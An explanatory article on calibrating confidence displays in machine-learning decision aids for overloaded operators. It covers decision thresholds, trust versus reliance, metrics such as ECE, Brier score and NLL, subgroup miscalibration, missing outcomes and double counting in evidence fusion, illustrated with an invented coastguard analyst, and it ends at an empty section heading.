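# Calibration of confidence displays in machine-learning decision aids for operators under information overload

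## What a confidence display is and what it means for one to be calibrated

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, classification or alert and leaves the decision to that person. Many decision aids use machine learning. Developers fit a model to past cases, and the model then combines the inputs of a new case (camera images, sensor readings, records, written reports) into one output. The aid may also show its confidence, meaning the probability that the output is correct. This confidence display can be a percentage, a word such as "likely" or a coloured bar. The operator who reads it is the person who uses the aid at work, such as a pilot, a clinician or an intelligence analyst.

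A confidence display is calibrated when its figures match how often the aid is right. For example, 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. This match matters most under information overload, when more information arrives than the operator can examine in the time available. Researchers have no single accepted definition of overload (Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti, 2023, *Dealing with information overload*), but the definitions all describe more information first improving decisions and then, beyond some point, worsening them. The time-based definition suits operators well because anyone can count cases and minutes. It goes back to the 1990s, and *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians* cites a version of it.

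### From input to decision

In an invented case, an analyst at a coastguard station works an eight-hour shift. Her decision aid searches satellite data for fishing vessels that have switched off their transponders, the radio devices that broadcast a ship's position. It flags 600 images during the shift. She can forward a flag to the patrol desk, drop it, or spend four minutes examining the file fully. Briefings and paperwork leave her 400 minutes for examinations, enough for 100 of the 600 flags.

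For image 214, the inputs are a radar image, a photograph partly under cloud and a transponder log with a six-hour gap. The model turns them into a raw score, say 1.4, on a scale with no fixed top or bottom. A second formula turns the score into a probability. One common choice, which Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, describe, is the logistic curve:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(s − m)))

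Here s is the raw score, m is the score at which confidence equals 50%, and w sets how steeply the curve rises there. The developers choose m and w to fit past images whose contents they know. With w = 1 and m = 2.25, a raw score of 1.4 becomes a confidence of 0.30. The screen shows "vessel, 30%", and the analyst forwards the flag, drops it or looks further.

The operator cannot tell from the screen whether 30% is right. Suppose the developers fitted the curve to clear summer images and the satellite now takes images through winter cloud. The same score may then belong to real vessels much less often. Refitting the curve to winter images might give m = 3.6, which would turn the score of 1.4 into 10%, but the aid still uses the summer values and shows 30%. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues covers only models that work in the setting where developers calibrated them, apart from changes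 in costs and in how common each class is, so it does not cover the change to winter cloud.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated formally, an aid is calibrated if, for every confidence figure p that it displays,

P(output is correct | displayed confidence = p) = p.

This condition applies to groups of cases. Image 214 either contains a vessel or does not, and if it shows only empty sea, that does not make a 30% flag wrong. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate the point with a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of them. Those forecasts were underconfident because the stated probability was below the observed share. One fewer rainy day would have closed the gap, which suggests that 15 cases are too few to judge calibration. The winter aid has the opposite fault, overconfidence.

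Two calibrated aids can show different figures for the same image because each figure describes a group of images. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes this point about rain forecasts. One calibrated forecast may give a day a 60% chance of rain and another 30%, because they group days differently.

A confidence display can be calibrated and still not help an operator decide what to check first. Suppose 60 of the analyst's 600 flags are real vessels, a base rate of 10%. An aid that shows 10% beside every flag is perfectly calibrated, but it gives her no reason to open one file before another, and 100 files picked at random will contain about ten vessels. Suppose a different aid shows 40% on 100 flags, 10% on another 100 and 2.5% on the remaining 400, and that 40, 10 and 10 of these are real. This aid is also calibrated, and she finds 40 vessels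 by opening the top 100 files. The gain comes from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones. A single figure for an aid's overall reliability has the same weakness as the constant 10%. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, observe that pilots and other operators who know only that figure struggle to judge when to follow the aid.

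Discrimination depends on the order of the figures, not their numerical level. If the useful aid printed 90%, 30% and 8% instead, the order would stay the same and the analyst would open the same 100 files. Calibration therefore adds nothing when she is only sorting and the number of checks is fixed. She needs it for the other 500 images, which she must judge by the figure alone.

An aid can be calibrated on average but not under particular conditions. Suppose it gives each of 100 images a 30% chance of containing a vessel, and 30 of them do, including 25 of the 50 clear images but only five of the 50 cloudy ones. The aid is calibrated over all 100 images, but the true share for cloudy images is 10%. Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem for patients with an unusual medical history. They also describe a stronger requirement, multicalibration, under which predictions must be calibrated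 within each of many subgroups as well as overall. For an operator with degraded inputs (noisy, missing, stale or deceptive), the subgroups that matter are conditions such as cloud or a failed sensor.

When an aid chooses among several classes and shows "fishing vessel 70%, cargo ship 20%, tanker 10%", full calibration requires all three numbers to match the observed shares. Many studies test only the highest number, which Silva Filho and colleagues call a much weaker notion of calibration. That is enough for an operator who only needs to know how likely the aid's answer is to be right, but the 10% also matters if a tanker in the wrong place would be a disaster.

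### When to act on the figure

Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm, here the patrol desk's wasted work, and C_miss the cost of dropping a real vessel. Count correct decisions as free. If the probability of a vessel is p, forwarding the flag costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average and dropping it costs p × C_miss. Forwarding is cheaper when

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The analyst should therefore forward every flag with at least a 20% chance of being right, including many that are probably wrong. The same reasoning applies to carrying an umbrella. Gopalan and Hu assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying one needlessly and 0.9 to getting wet, so a person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%.

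Suppose the display shows 0.3 on each of 100 images when the true probability of a vessel is 0.1. The analyst forwards them all, and 90 turn out to be false alarms, for a loss of 90 units. Had she dropped them, she would have missed ten vessels, for a loss of 40. The inflated figure led her to the wrong decision and added 50 units of loss. An error of the same size elsewhere on the scale may do no harm. If the display shows 0.7 and the true probability is 0.5, she forwards the flag, which is still the right decision. The error changes her decision only when the displayed and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

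Since thresholds differ between operators and change with circumstances, a display that serves all of them must be calibrated at every confidence level. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a figure is calibrated, no rule that uses the figure alone can do better, on average, than treating it as the true probability, whatever the payoffs. Conversely, if treating the figure as the true probability is the best such rule for every possible decision, the figure must be calibrated. The theorem also suggests measuring miscalibration by the payoff an operator loses by taking the figure at face value. The more common measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

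An operator who has seen enough cases with their outcomes can, in principle, learn to correct for a miscalibrated figure. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which a stated 0.4 really means 0.2 and a stated 0.6 really means 0.8. The coastguard analyst is badly placed to learn such a correction because she rarely finds out what was in the images she dropped, and the correction changes with the weather.

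*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures a case in which a software gate, rather than an analyst, decides whether a model's output takes effect or goes to a reviewer. A wrong automatic action carries the same penalty as ten reviews, so the gate should let an output through only when the model's confidence is above 0.9. On Portuguese test items, that threshold gave one well-calibrated model a penalty of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 that came from tuning the threshold on data. A badly calibrated model's penalty was 0.99, about the same as reviewing everything if a review counts as one unit. The two models may also differ in accuracy, so it is fairer to compare the second model with itself after recalibration, an adjustment of the confidence figures after training, which reduced its penalty to 0.79. Recalibration can also make results worse. When a wrong action carried the same penalty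 as a hundred reviews, the same kind of adjustment raised another model's penalty from 0.83 to 1.01.

### Trust and reliance

The theorem concerns an operator who takes the figure at face value and weighs costs correctly. Real operators also have an attitude towards the aid, which researchers describe as calibrated or not. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid, and it can differ from trust. The analyst may distrust her aid and still forward whatever it flags because the queue leaves her no alternative.

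*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people agree with an aid detects neither error. Someone who accepts every output of an aid that is right 95% of the time will appear to have excellent judgment without having evaluated any of the outputs. Researchers often measure reliance by agreement anyway. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that they use largely the same measures for calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two concepts are distinct. An experiment reported as improving trust may therefore have recorded only a change in behaviour.

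### Three points of failure

A confidence display can fail because the figure is wrong, the operator misreads it, or the operator has no time to use it.

The winter aid displays a wrong figure. A display of 0.3 will mislead even a careful analyst if the true figure is 0.1 and she has no other information. Only the developers can fix this, by recalibrating the aid or building a model that handles cloudy images. Tests on the model alone can detect the fault if the test images include cloudy ones.

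An analyst can misread a correct figure. If 30% is correct and she takes it to mean "probably nothing", she drops a flag that lies above her threshold of 0.2. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, describes several ways this happens. People attach different numbers to words such as "possibly" and "probably". Numbers are more precise, but many at once are hard to take in, and both experts and lay people misunderstand graphs of uncertainty. Trust also tends to lag behind changes in an aid's reliability, so an analyst who learned in summer that the figures were good may still trust them in December, after they have become less reliable. Researchers can find these problems only through experiments with people, not through tests on models.

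The analyst may also understand an accurate confidence figure but have no time to use it. If 40 flags arrive in the last ten minutes of her shift, she may forward or drop the whole batch without reading the percentages. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. An experiment without time pressure will not detect this failure, even if it measures participants' understanding well.

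### Why overload makes the figure matter more

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) offers a simple formula for the share of outputs that people can check:

share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)}

G is the number of outputs, κ the human time each check takes, V the human time available, and m the share of checking that software can do alone. The analyst has 600 flagged images and 400 minutes, each check takes four minutes, and software can do none of the checking alone, so she can check 100 images, or one sixth. If the number of flags doubles, she can check one twelfth. The formula doesn't determine which images she should check or what she should do with the others, so she uses the confidence figure to decide both.

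Without a confidence display, an operator has no grounds for checking less than all of an aid's output. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that a tool with no confidence signal required review of 100% of its output. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the chosen tolerance on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. The citations account for part of that drop, but the result does not separate their effect from that of the stated confidence.

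Checking protects an operator from a wrong confidence figure, but overload prevents checking, and the coastguard example shows how the harm grows. A false alarm still counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 4, and we assume that a full examination always settles the matter, at a loss of c. Examining an image is then worthwhile when c is smaller than both 1 − p, the expected loss from forwarding it, and 4p, the expected loss from dropping it. An examination takes four minutes on any shift, but c is higher on a crowded shift than on a quiet one because each examination pushes another image out of the queue. The results for an image with a displayed confidence of 0.3 and a true probability of 0.1 are as follows.

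| Cost of an examination (c) | Examine if p is between | Her choice, believing 0.3 | Best choice at 0.1 | Average loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 and 0.80 | examine | examine | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 and 0.40 | examine | drop | 0.2 |
| 0.8 or more | no value | forward | drop | 0.5 |

A wrong confidence figure does no harm on a quiet shift, because the operator looks at the image anyway, but on a crowded shift she decides the case by the figure alone.

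Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, find a similar effect in a mathematical model of offices where AI drafts wait for human review. As the queue grows, a reviewer who minimises costs sets a higher risk threshold for checking drafts, so more low- and medium-risk drafts go through unchecked. The reviewer also spends less effort on the risky drafts that still get checked. The model describes an ideal reviewer and includes no observations of real ones. Studies of people point the same way, though the causes are less deliberate. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not prevent this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave AI advice more weight under time pressure than without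 it (0.54 against 0.48 on a normalised scale).

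## How miscalibration is measured

Evaluators measure miscalibration from a log that records, for each past output, the confidence the aid displayed and whether the output was correct. Because calibration applies to groups of cases, they sort outputs with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were correct.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

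A reliability diagram plots this comparison with one point per bin, showing average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the aid is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) warns that the diagram doesn't show how many outputs each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent five cases or 5,000.

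Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number and takes those counts into account:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n is the number of outputs, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that were correct, and conf_b their average confidence. Suppose an aid assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 outputs, 70 of which are correct, and 0.6 to another 100, 60 of which are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none. Each bin holds half the outputs, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

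A second aid that was 10 points off at every confidence level would have the same ECE. An operator who acts only on outputs marked 0.9 would be much worse off with the first, which is off by 20 points at that level. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here. Some benchmarks for language models take the square root of the average squared gap. This gives large gaps more weight and yields 0.14 in this example, so the results are not comparable with ECE.

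ECE also leaves out the direction of the error. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of models for satellite images, adds a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 0.75 − 0.65 = +0.10, so the aid is overconfident. However, opposite errors cancel in the signed gap. If 80 of the 100 outputs marked 0.6 had been correct, the signed gap would be zero and the ECE 0.20.

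### The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood

ECE does not measure discrimination. A model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has a calibration error of exactly zero (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*). The aid in the example could reach zero by displaying 0.65 on all 200 outputs.

The Brier score penalises the lost discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

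Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence of output i, and y_i is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if not. Lower is better. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the score to Brier in 1950 and credits Murphy with splitting it, in 1973, into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (conf_b − acc_b)² over the bins, weighted by their size. It measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad, despite the name.
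- Resolution is the weighted average of (acc_b − acc)², where acc is the overall accuracy. It is high when the confidence figure separates outputs that are usually right from outputs that are often wrong.
- Uncertainty is acc × (1 − acc), the score of an aid that always states its overall accuracy.

The split is exact when all outputs in a bin have the same confidence. In the example, reliability is 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02, resolution is 0.0025 and uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the score is 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

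The negative log-likelihood (NLL) assigns a penalty of −ln(c) to each correct output and −ln(1 − c) to each wrong one, then averages the penalties. When an aid gives a probability to each of several classes, the penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the true class. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same three-way split exists for every strictly proper score, meaning one that a forecaster can optimise only by stating the true probability. The Brier score and the NLL are both strictly proper.

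The table compares three ways of labelling the same 200 outputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no discrimination.

| Confidence shown on the two groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | NLL | AUROC |
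|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.2450 | 0.719 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2250 | 0.642 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.50 |

The second and third rows have the same ECE, but the second has a better Brier score and NLL. The useless constant also scores better than the original display on both measures, because the original's miscalibration worsens its scores more than its slight discrimination improves them. A total score can therefore mislead an operator who only needs to sort her queue, so evaluators should also report calibration and discrimination separately.

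The NLL differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. The penalty for a wrong output is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no upper limit under the NLL. Suppose an aid is right 99% of the time. If it always displays 99.9% confidence, its ECE is 0.009 and its NLL is 0.070. If it always displays 99.99%, its ECE barely changes, to 0.0099, but its NLL rises to 0.092. The first display understates the error rate by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100, which matters a great deal to an operator who skips the check only when an error is very unlikely. Because the penalty is unlimited, a few confident errors can dominate the NLL, including apparent errors caused by wrong reference labels.

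Neither score measures calibration alone. Guo and colleagues found that a network's NLL worsened late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a worse NLL need not mean more mistakes. The Brier score's uncertainty term in a rain forecast depends only on the weather, but when the event is "the aid's output was correct", it depends on the aid's own accuracy. In the second case, an aid that is always wrong and always states 0% gets a perfect score. Comparisons between aids need the version that Lehmann and colleagues use, which scores the probabilities of all classes against the true class and ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

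### How pooling hides failure

Suppose an aid displays a confidence of 0.8 with every output. It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 65% of the time in fog, and the test set contains equal numbers of clear and foggy cases. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. In fog, however, the aid is 15 points overconfident, and an operator who accepts every output will be wrong 35% of the time when she expects 20%.

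Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, explain why recalibration, the usual repair, fails here. They split the Brier score differently, into three terms: miscalibration, the loss from compressing the inputs into one figure, and the uncertainty that remains even with all the inputs. In the fog example, the miscalibration term is zero and the compression term is 0.15² = 0.0225. Recalibration can reduce only the miscalibration term, because it replaces every displayed 0.8 with the same new figure. To reduce the compression term, the developers have to let the displayed figure depend on visibility, either inside the model or by fitting a separate curve for fog. An aid that displayed 0.95 in clear weather and 0.65 in fog would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375.

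The zero also depends on the mix of weather in the test set. In a month when 80% of cases are foggy, the same aid is right 71% of the time, and even its pooled figure is 9 points too high.

Pooled figures also hide larger gaps in real evaluations. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a model that predicts early on whether a software agent will complete its task. After a correction for how common success and failure were, the pooled gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, but three individual combinations of target and prediction type had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142.

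Evaluators must therefore report calibration separately for each input condition. A report on a decision aid needs one line for each state that degrades its inputs, such as fog, night, a failed sensor or a stale record. Each line should give the number of cases, the average confidence, the accuracy and the signed gap. Lehmann and colleagues come close to this format. They test under simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five levels of severity, and report accuracy and signed gap for each. None of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that they audited gave any calibration metric.

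The conditions must be observable before the outcome is known, as fog is to an operator. Matta and colleagues illustrate the danger of subgroups with the set of questions that a model answers wrongly, on which any confidence above zero is too high. The mathematics is right, but no aid could pass that test, and no operator could use the result, because operators don't know in advance which outputs are wrong.

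A single summary over many conditions can still hide a large error in a rare one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a formula for multicalibration error that multiplies each condition's signed gap by the share of cases in that condition and takes the largest result. A 15-point error in fog contributes 0.075 if fog occurs in half the cases, but only 0.003 if it occurs in 2% of them. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multicalibration, likewise offers its guarantee for large subsets. Rare failures are often the ones an operator most needs to know about, so their gaps belong in the report unweighted.

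When nobody knows which conditions matter, the method in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) can search for them. It takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each case, learns a map of the inputs that places cases with similar calibration errors close together, and averages the differences within each neighbourhood. A penalty stops the method from giving each case its own neighbourhood, where the average would be noise. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested it on 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The pooled diagram looked nearly perfect, but the estimated calibration errors correlated at 0.95 with the true ones on test cases. Developers can use such a map to decide where to look. An operator would still need a name for each region, such as "radar image taken in heavy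 rain", to adjust to it.

### Bins and sample size

The reported error also depends on how evaluators draw the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plot 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins of equal width, and the three diagrams differ drastically. The problem can persist even with large data sets. Language models tend to output round confidence figures such as 90, 95 and 100%, so moving a boundary slightly can shift a whole cluster of outputs into another bin. For one such model, GPT-5.2, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

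Wide bins hide errors that cancel out when averaged. Suppose that half the outputs in a bin have a stated confidence of 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have a stated confidence of 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE even though every confidence figure in it is 10 points off. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, leaving sampling error aside, binning can lower the apparent calibration error but not raise it. Narrow bins, however, each hold too few cases to estimate accuracy well.

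The standard error of a bin's accuracy, which is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, is

√(a × (1 − a) / n)

where a is the true accuracy and n the number of independent cases. At 90% accuracy, 144 cases give a standard error of 2.5 points, so the observed accuracy will usually fall within 5 points of the true one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 cases. In the fog example, where accuracy is 65%, a standard error of 2.5 points takes 364 cases. Ten bins in each of five weather conditions, with 144 cases in every bin, would take 7,200 known outcomes. Detecting a large fault is much cheaper. With 40 foggy cases the standard error is about 7.5 points, so a 15-point gap already stands out, though its exact size remains unclear.

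Sampling error does not average out in the ECE, because the formula counts every gap as positive. A perfectly calibrated aid whose bins each have a standard error of 2.5 points will have an ECE of about 0.02, or about 0.04 with a quarter as many cases per bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar bias for the squared version of the measure and shows that the bias vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many cases.

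Many evaluators use bins with equal numbers of outputs. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does so because bins of equal width leave the low end of the scale nearly empty, and it uses a rule that gives 11 bins for 1,000 items. Dimitriadis and colleagues object that equal-count bins are still unstable when many outputs have the same confidence value. Their method derives the bins from the data. It sorts outputs by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-confidence group has lower accuracy, until accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and the remaining groups become the bins. This works only if higher confidence means higher accuracy, which is plausible for most aids but could fail under deception.

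Evaluators also draw a band around the diagonal that shows how far a calibrated aid's curve would stray by chance with the same number of cases. A curve inside the band gives little evidence of miscalibration, though with few cases the band is wide enough to hide a serious fault. The calculation treats cases as independent, but 600 satellite images taken through the same bank of cloud carry much less information than 600 from different days. Evaluators who count them as 600 independent cases will be too sure of the result.

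### When outcomes are missing

All these measures require knowing whether each output was correct. Organisations often learn this only for the cases they acted on. If the coastguard analyst forwards every flag at or above 20% and drops the rest, the station's log contains no evidence about how accurate the figures below 20% are.

Calibration estimates from the log can also be wrong for figures above the threshold. Suppose the aid shows 30% on each of 200 images, and the analyst forwards the 100 that look most like ships and drops the rest. Patrols find vessels in 30 of the forwarded images, so the display appears calibrated. If ten of the dropped images also contained vessels, the true share is 40 out of 200, or 20%, and the display is overconfident by 10 points. The share is higher among the forwarded images because the analyst picked those more likely to contain vessels. Without outcomes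 for the dropped images, the station can conclude only that the true share lies between 15%, if none of them contained a vessel, and 65%, if all did.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the dropped cases. If the station examines 20 of the 100 dropped images and finds two vessels, each represents five among the dropped images, and the estimate for all 200 images is again 20%. With only 20 checks, the estimated share of dropped images that contain vessels has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the station would have to accumulate checks over many shifts. Checking also takes time away from a queue that is already too long, so overloaded organisations tend to have the weakest evidence about their aids.

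Acting on a warning can also change the outcome. When a hospital's aid warns that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, a simple log records the warning as false. Randomly sampling ignored warnings does not fix this, so evaluators need either a period in which the aid runs without showing its warnings to staff or a model of the treatment's effect.

### Checking the uncertainty of a position

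Some aids estimate a quantity rather than a class. For example, a tracking aid may mark a ship's position on a map and draw a circle around it to show the uncertainty. Such an estimate is almost never exactly right, so evaluators compare its error with the displayed spread instead of counting correct outputs.

For one coordinate, they square the error and divide it by the stated variance. If the stated variance is correct, this ratio averages 1 over many estimates. For a position with two coordinates and independent errors, the two ratios added together average 2. When the errors are correlated, the calculation uses the full covariance matrix P, which holds the variances and the correlation:

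q = eᵀ P⁻¹ e

where e is the vector of errors. Engineers call q the normalised estimation error squared.

Suppose the aid states a standard deviation of 100 metres in each direction, and the ship is 150 metres north and 200 metres east of the estimate. Then q, the sum of the squared errors measured in standard deviations, is 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. A correctly calibrated aid with normally distributed errors would exceed that value about 4% of the time, so one such case is weak evidence of miscalibration. Over 50 independent estimates, the average q of such an aid falls between about 1.5 and 2.6 in 95% of trials. An average of 4.5 would mean that the aid is overconfident and that the standard deviation of its errors is about 150 metres, not 100. An average well below 1.5 would mean that the aid's uncertainty circles are too large.

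Pooling is as misleading here as it is with ECE, since an average of 2 may combine 0.8 in clear weather with 3.2 in fog. A constant offset in the estimates also raises q, even if the stated spread is right, so evaluators should also check the average error. The test needs the true position, which is seldom available in operation. A common substitute takes the difference between each new sensor reading and the reading the aid predicted, squares it, and divides it by the predicted variance of that difference. A sensor with a constant bias can pass this check, because the track settles around the biased readings and then predicts them well.

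### Measuring the operator

One measure for experiments with people applies ECE to the operator's beliefs. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked participants to judge from the displayed confidence whether an AI's answer was correct. At each confidence level, the researchers compared the AI's actual accuracy with its perceived accuracy, the share of answers that participants judged correct. They then averaged the gaps as in ECE.

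Yes-or-no judgments are an imperfect record of belief. If a participant knows that outputs marked 70% are right 70% of the time and wants to make as many correct judgments as possible, she should answer "correct" for every one of them. Her perceived accuracy would then be 100%, 30 points above the actual accuracy, although her belief is exactly right. The problem is small in Li and Steyvers's experiment, where the displayed confidence allowed an ideal observer to judge 97% of answers correctly, but it would be large with an ordinary aid. Asking participants for a probability avoids this problem.

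Li and Steyvers also fit a curve that describes how a person reads the display:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the displayed confidence and v is the accuracy the person perceives. Someone who takes the figure at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. A higher b means more trust at every level, and a w below 1 means the person responds too little to differences in confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 0.5 reads 90% as 75%. Estimating two numbers takes fewer trials than estimating a separate gap for each of the 11 confidence levels.

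Researchers measure reliance by counting the operator's decisions. The over-reliance rate is the share of the aid's wrong outputs that the operator follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its correct outputs that she rejects. Suppose an aid gives 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong, and an operator follows 144 of the right ones and 24 of the wrong ones. She agrees with the aid 84% of the time, with an over-reliance rate of 60% (24/40) and an under-reliance rate of 10% (16/160).

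She makes 144 + 16 = 160 correct decisions, an accuracy of 80%. If she scores 70% without the aid, the change in decision accuracy is +10 points, which would count as a success in many experiments. But the aid alone also scores 80%, so she would have done equally well by accepting all of its recommendations. A fair test of a confidence display compares the operator using it with three baselines: the operator alone, the aid alone, and the operator using the same aid with the confidence hidden. Where a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the comparison should use the total loss, because two operators with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

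*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, counts reliance more strictly. Participants answer first, then see the AI's advice with its confidence, and may change their answer. Automation bias, the paper's measure of over-reliance, covers only cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the number of people who switched to a wrong answer divided by the number who kept the right one. If ten switch and 20 do not, the result is 0.5. Conservatism bias, the measure of under-reliance, covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the number who stayed wrong divided by the number who corrected themselves. Both figures are odds, so they can exceed 1 and are not comparable with the percentages above.

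Recording people's answers before they see the advice shows whom the advice persuaded and who already agreed with it. But this requires them to work through each case first, which an operator with 600 flags and time for 100 cannot do. Such measures may therefore understate how much an overloaded operator depends on the displayed figure.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the reliability and resolution terms of the Brier score to people's own probability judgments. It notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 trials or more. An experiment with 20 cases per person can compare group averages, but it has too few cases to identify which operators misread the display.

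## Why combining many inputs can inflate confidence

Fusion combines several inputs about the same object or question into one estimate. When the inputs agree, the displayed confidence should rise, because together they are better evidence than one alone. But it can rise more than the evidence justifies, even when no single input is faulty. This happens when the aid counts the same evidence more than once, uses an outdated base rate, or discards disagreement between inputs. Showing operators only the highest scores can have the same effect.

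### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p / (1 − p). Each report has a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more likely the report is if a vessel is present than if the sea is empty. For independent reports,

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Reports are independent in this sense if an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

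Suppose 1% of places contain a vessel, so the prior odds are 1/99, and ten independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of a vessel. The product of the ratios is 1,024, so the final odds are 1,024/99, a probability of 91%. If the ten reports are all copies of one radio message, they should count as one report, and the correct odds are 2/99, a probability of 2%. An aid that multiplies all ten ratios still displays 91%. Similarly, if it counts ten copies of a report that the sea is empty as independent, it displays too low a probability that a vessel is present.

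Most real inputs fall somewhere between exact copies and full independence. If the readings' errors are normally distributed with equal variance, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then k readings are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, a standard result cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026). The table applies this formula to the ten reports, assuming all ten readings are equally strong.

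| Correlation between errors | Independent reports that the ten are worth | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |

An aid that assumes independence displays 91% in every row, which is 63 points too high even at a correlation of 0.1. Adding inputs makes the error worse. At that correlation, no number of reports can carry more information than ten independent ones, but the confidence the aid displays keeps rising with each report.

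Shao and colleagues also work out the values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. If the errors are uncorrelated, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports, and the correct probability, starting from even odds, is 86%. The three reports are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 (74%), 1.27 at 0.6 (69%) and 1 if they are copies (65%). The obvious remedy, counting each source once, gives 65% in all four cases, so it discards evidence unless the reports are exact copies. When Shao and colleagues told four language models to count each source once for uncorrelated reports, three moved further from the correct probability.

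### Double counting in tracking networks

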